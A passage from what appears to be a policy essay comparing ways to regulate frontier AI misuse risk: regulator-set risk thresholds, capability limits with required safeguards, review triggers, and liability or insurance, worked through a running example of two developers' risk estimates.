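A public body could fix the tolerable risk and let each developer propose how to meet it, much as HSE does with oil platforms. A useful mechanism in Thomas's plan would let the public supervisor order the industry body to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline. If the proposal was inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own rule.

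The design needs a regulator that can refuse a release and has the staff to argue about the evidence. Suppose it sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year and rejects Developer A, whose model carries a risk of 1 in 500. Developer A could restrict access, as Developer B did. Or it could return with a new estimate that assumes only five attackers a year and filters that stop 90% of attempts instead of 80%:

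5 × 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 10,000.

A developer could meet the threshold without changing its model by lowering its estimate of the number of attackers. The regulator could make this much harder by supplying that number itself, from government intelligence, and leaving the developer to prove how well its filters work. If the official number were wrong, every developer's risk estimate would be wrong, but a single correction would fix them all. The regulator must also keep control of the important assumptions, which the FAA failed to do when it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

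#### A public capability limit with private safeguards

A regulator could instead name a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through a laboratory step that novices normally fail, and require safeguards on any model that has it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis's proposed body would already develop capability benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Testers could apply such a limit now, without estimating how many attackers exist.

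The limit needs tests that stay secret and keep up with the models, and a minimum standard for safeguards. Without that standard, it fails in the running example. Developers A and B have identical models, so both cross the limit, and both have safeguards, but the risk that remains with A's safeguards is 25 times as high as with B's. A regulator that required safeguards to stop at least 80% of dangerous attempts would approve both developers, and would have chosen a tolerable level of risk without saying so.

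#### A provisional number that triggers review

Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could require a company to notify a regulator, get permission to proceed or pay for deeper tests by outsiders, instead of automatically leading to a ban. This suits uncertain estimates, since a mistaken figure would cause a delay rather than decide the outcome. Companies would also have less reason to lower their estimates than under an automatic ban.

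If the trigger were 1 in 10,000, Developer A, with an estimated risk of 1 in 500, would go to review, and Developer B, with an estimate of 1 in 12,500, would not. But estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the regulator applied the trigger to the top of the plausible range, B's risk would count as 1 in 1,250, and it would go to review too. Nearly every frontier model might then end up in the queue that Sacks warns about.

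The law would have to require a numeric estimate, or a company could avoid review by writing "unlikely". It would also have to set a deadline, give the reviewer a veto and make the reviewer publish reasons. Even then, the reviewer might approve Developer A because nobody had said what should happen when an estimate exceeds the trigger. Published decisions could gradually settle that and give the regulator a basis for a firmer limit.

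#### Limits set by insurers or courts

Liability makes developers pay for harm, and compulsory insurance makes them pay in advance through premiums based on the risk. An insurer that expected to lose money would refuse cover or demand better safeguards, so insurers would in effect set the threshold.

In the hypothetical release, the firm would accept the same 0.5% risk as society if it were liable for $4 trillion of the damage, because $20 billion / $4 trillion = 0.5%. If it were liable for the full $10 trillion, it would accept only a 0.2% risk, which is stricter than society's limit because the firm receives only part of the benefit. But the firm does not have $4 trillion, and no insurer could pay that much. Since 1957, American law has capped what nuclear reactor operators must pay after an accident, partly because insurers would not offer unlimited cover.

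The novice case exposes a different weakness of liability, which makes developers pay for harm but does not forbid any level of risk. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people and a court would award $10 million for each death, or $10 billion in total. A large developer could pay that. But at a risk of 1 in 500 per year, Developer A's expected liability is only $20 million a year. Restricting the model to vetted users would probably cost it more than that in lost sales, so it would keep the model open to everyone and accept a risk 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

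Victims would also have to prove that the developer's model contributed to the attack, which would be difficult if the attacker had used several models. Lawsuits tend to come after the harm. For example, CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports that 38 lawsuits in a US federal court accuse OpenAI of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in British Columbia.

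Insurers would be more useful for frequent harms of limited size, such as ordinary cybercrime, because they can learn from past claims. For larger risks, they could still check a developer's estimate, since they would lose money if it were too low.
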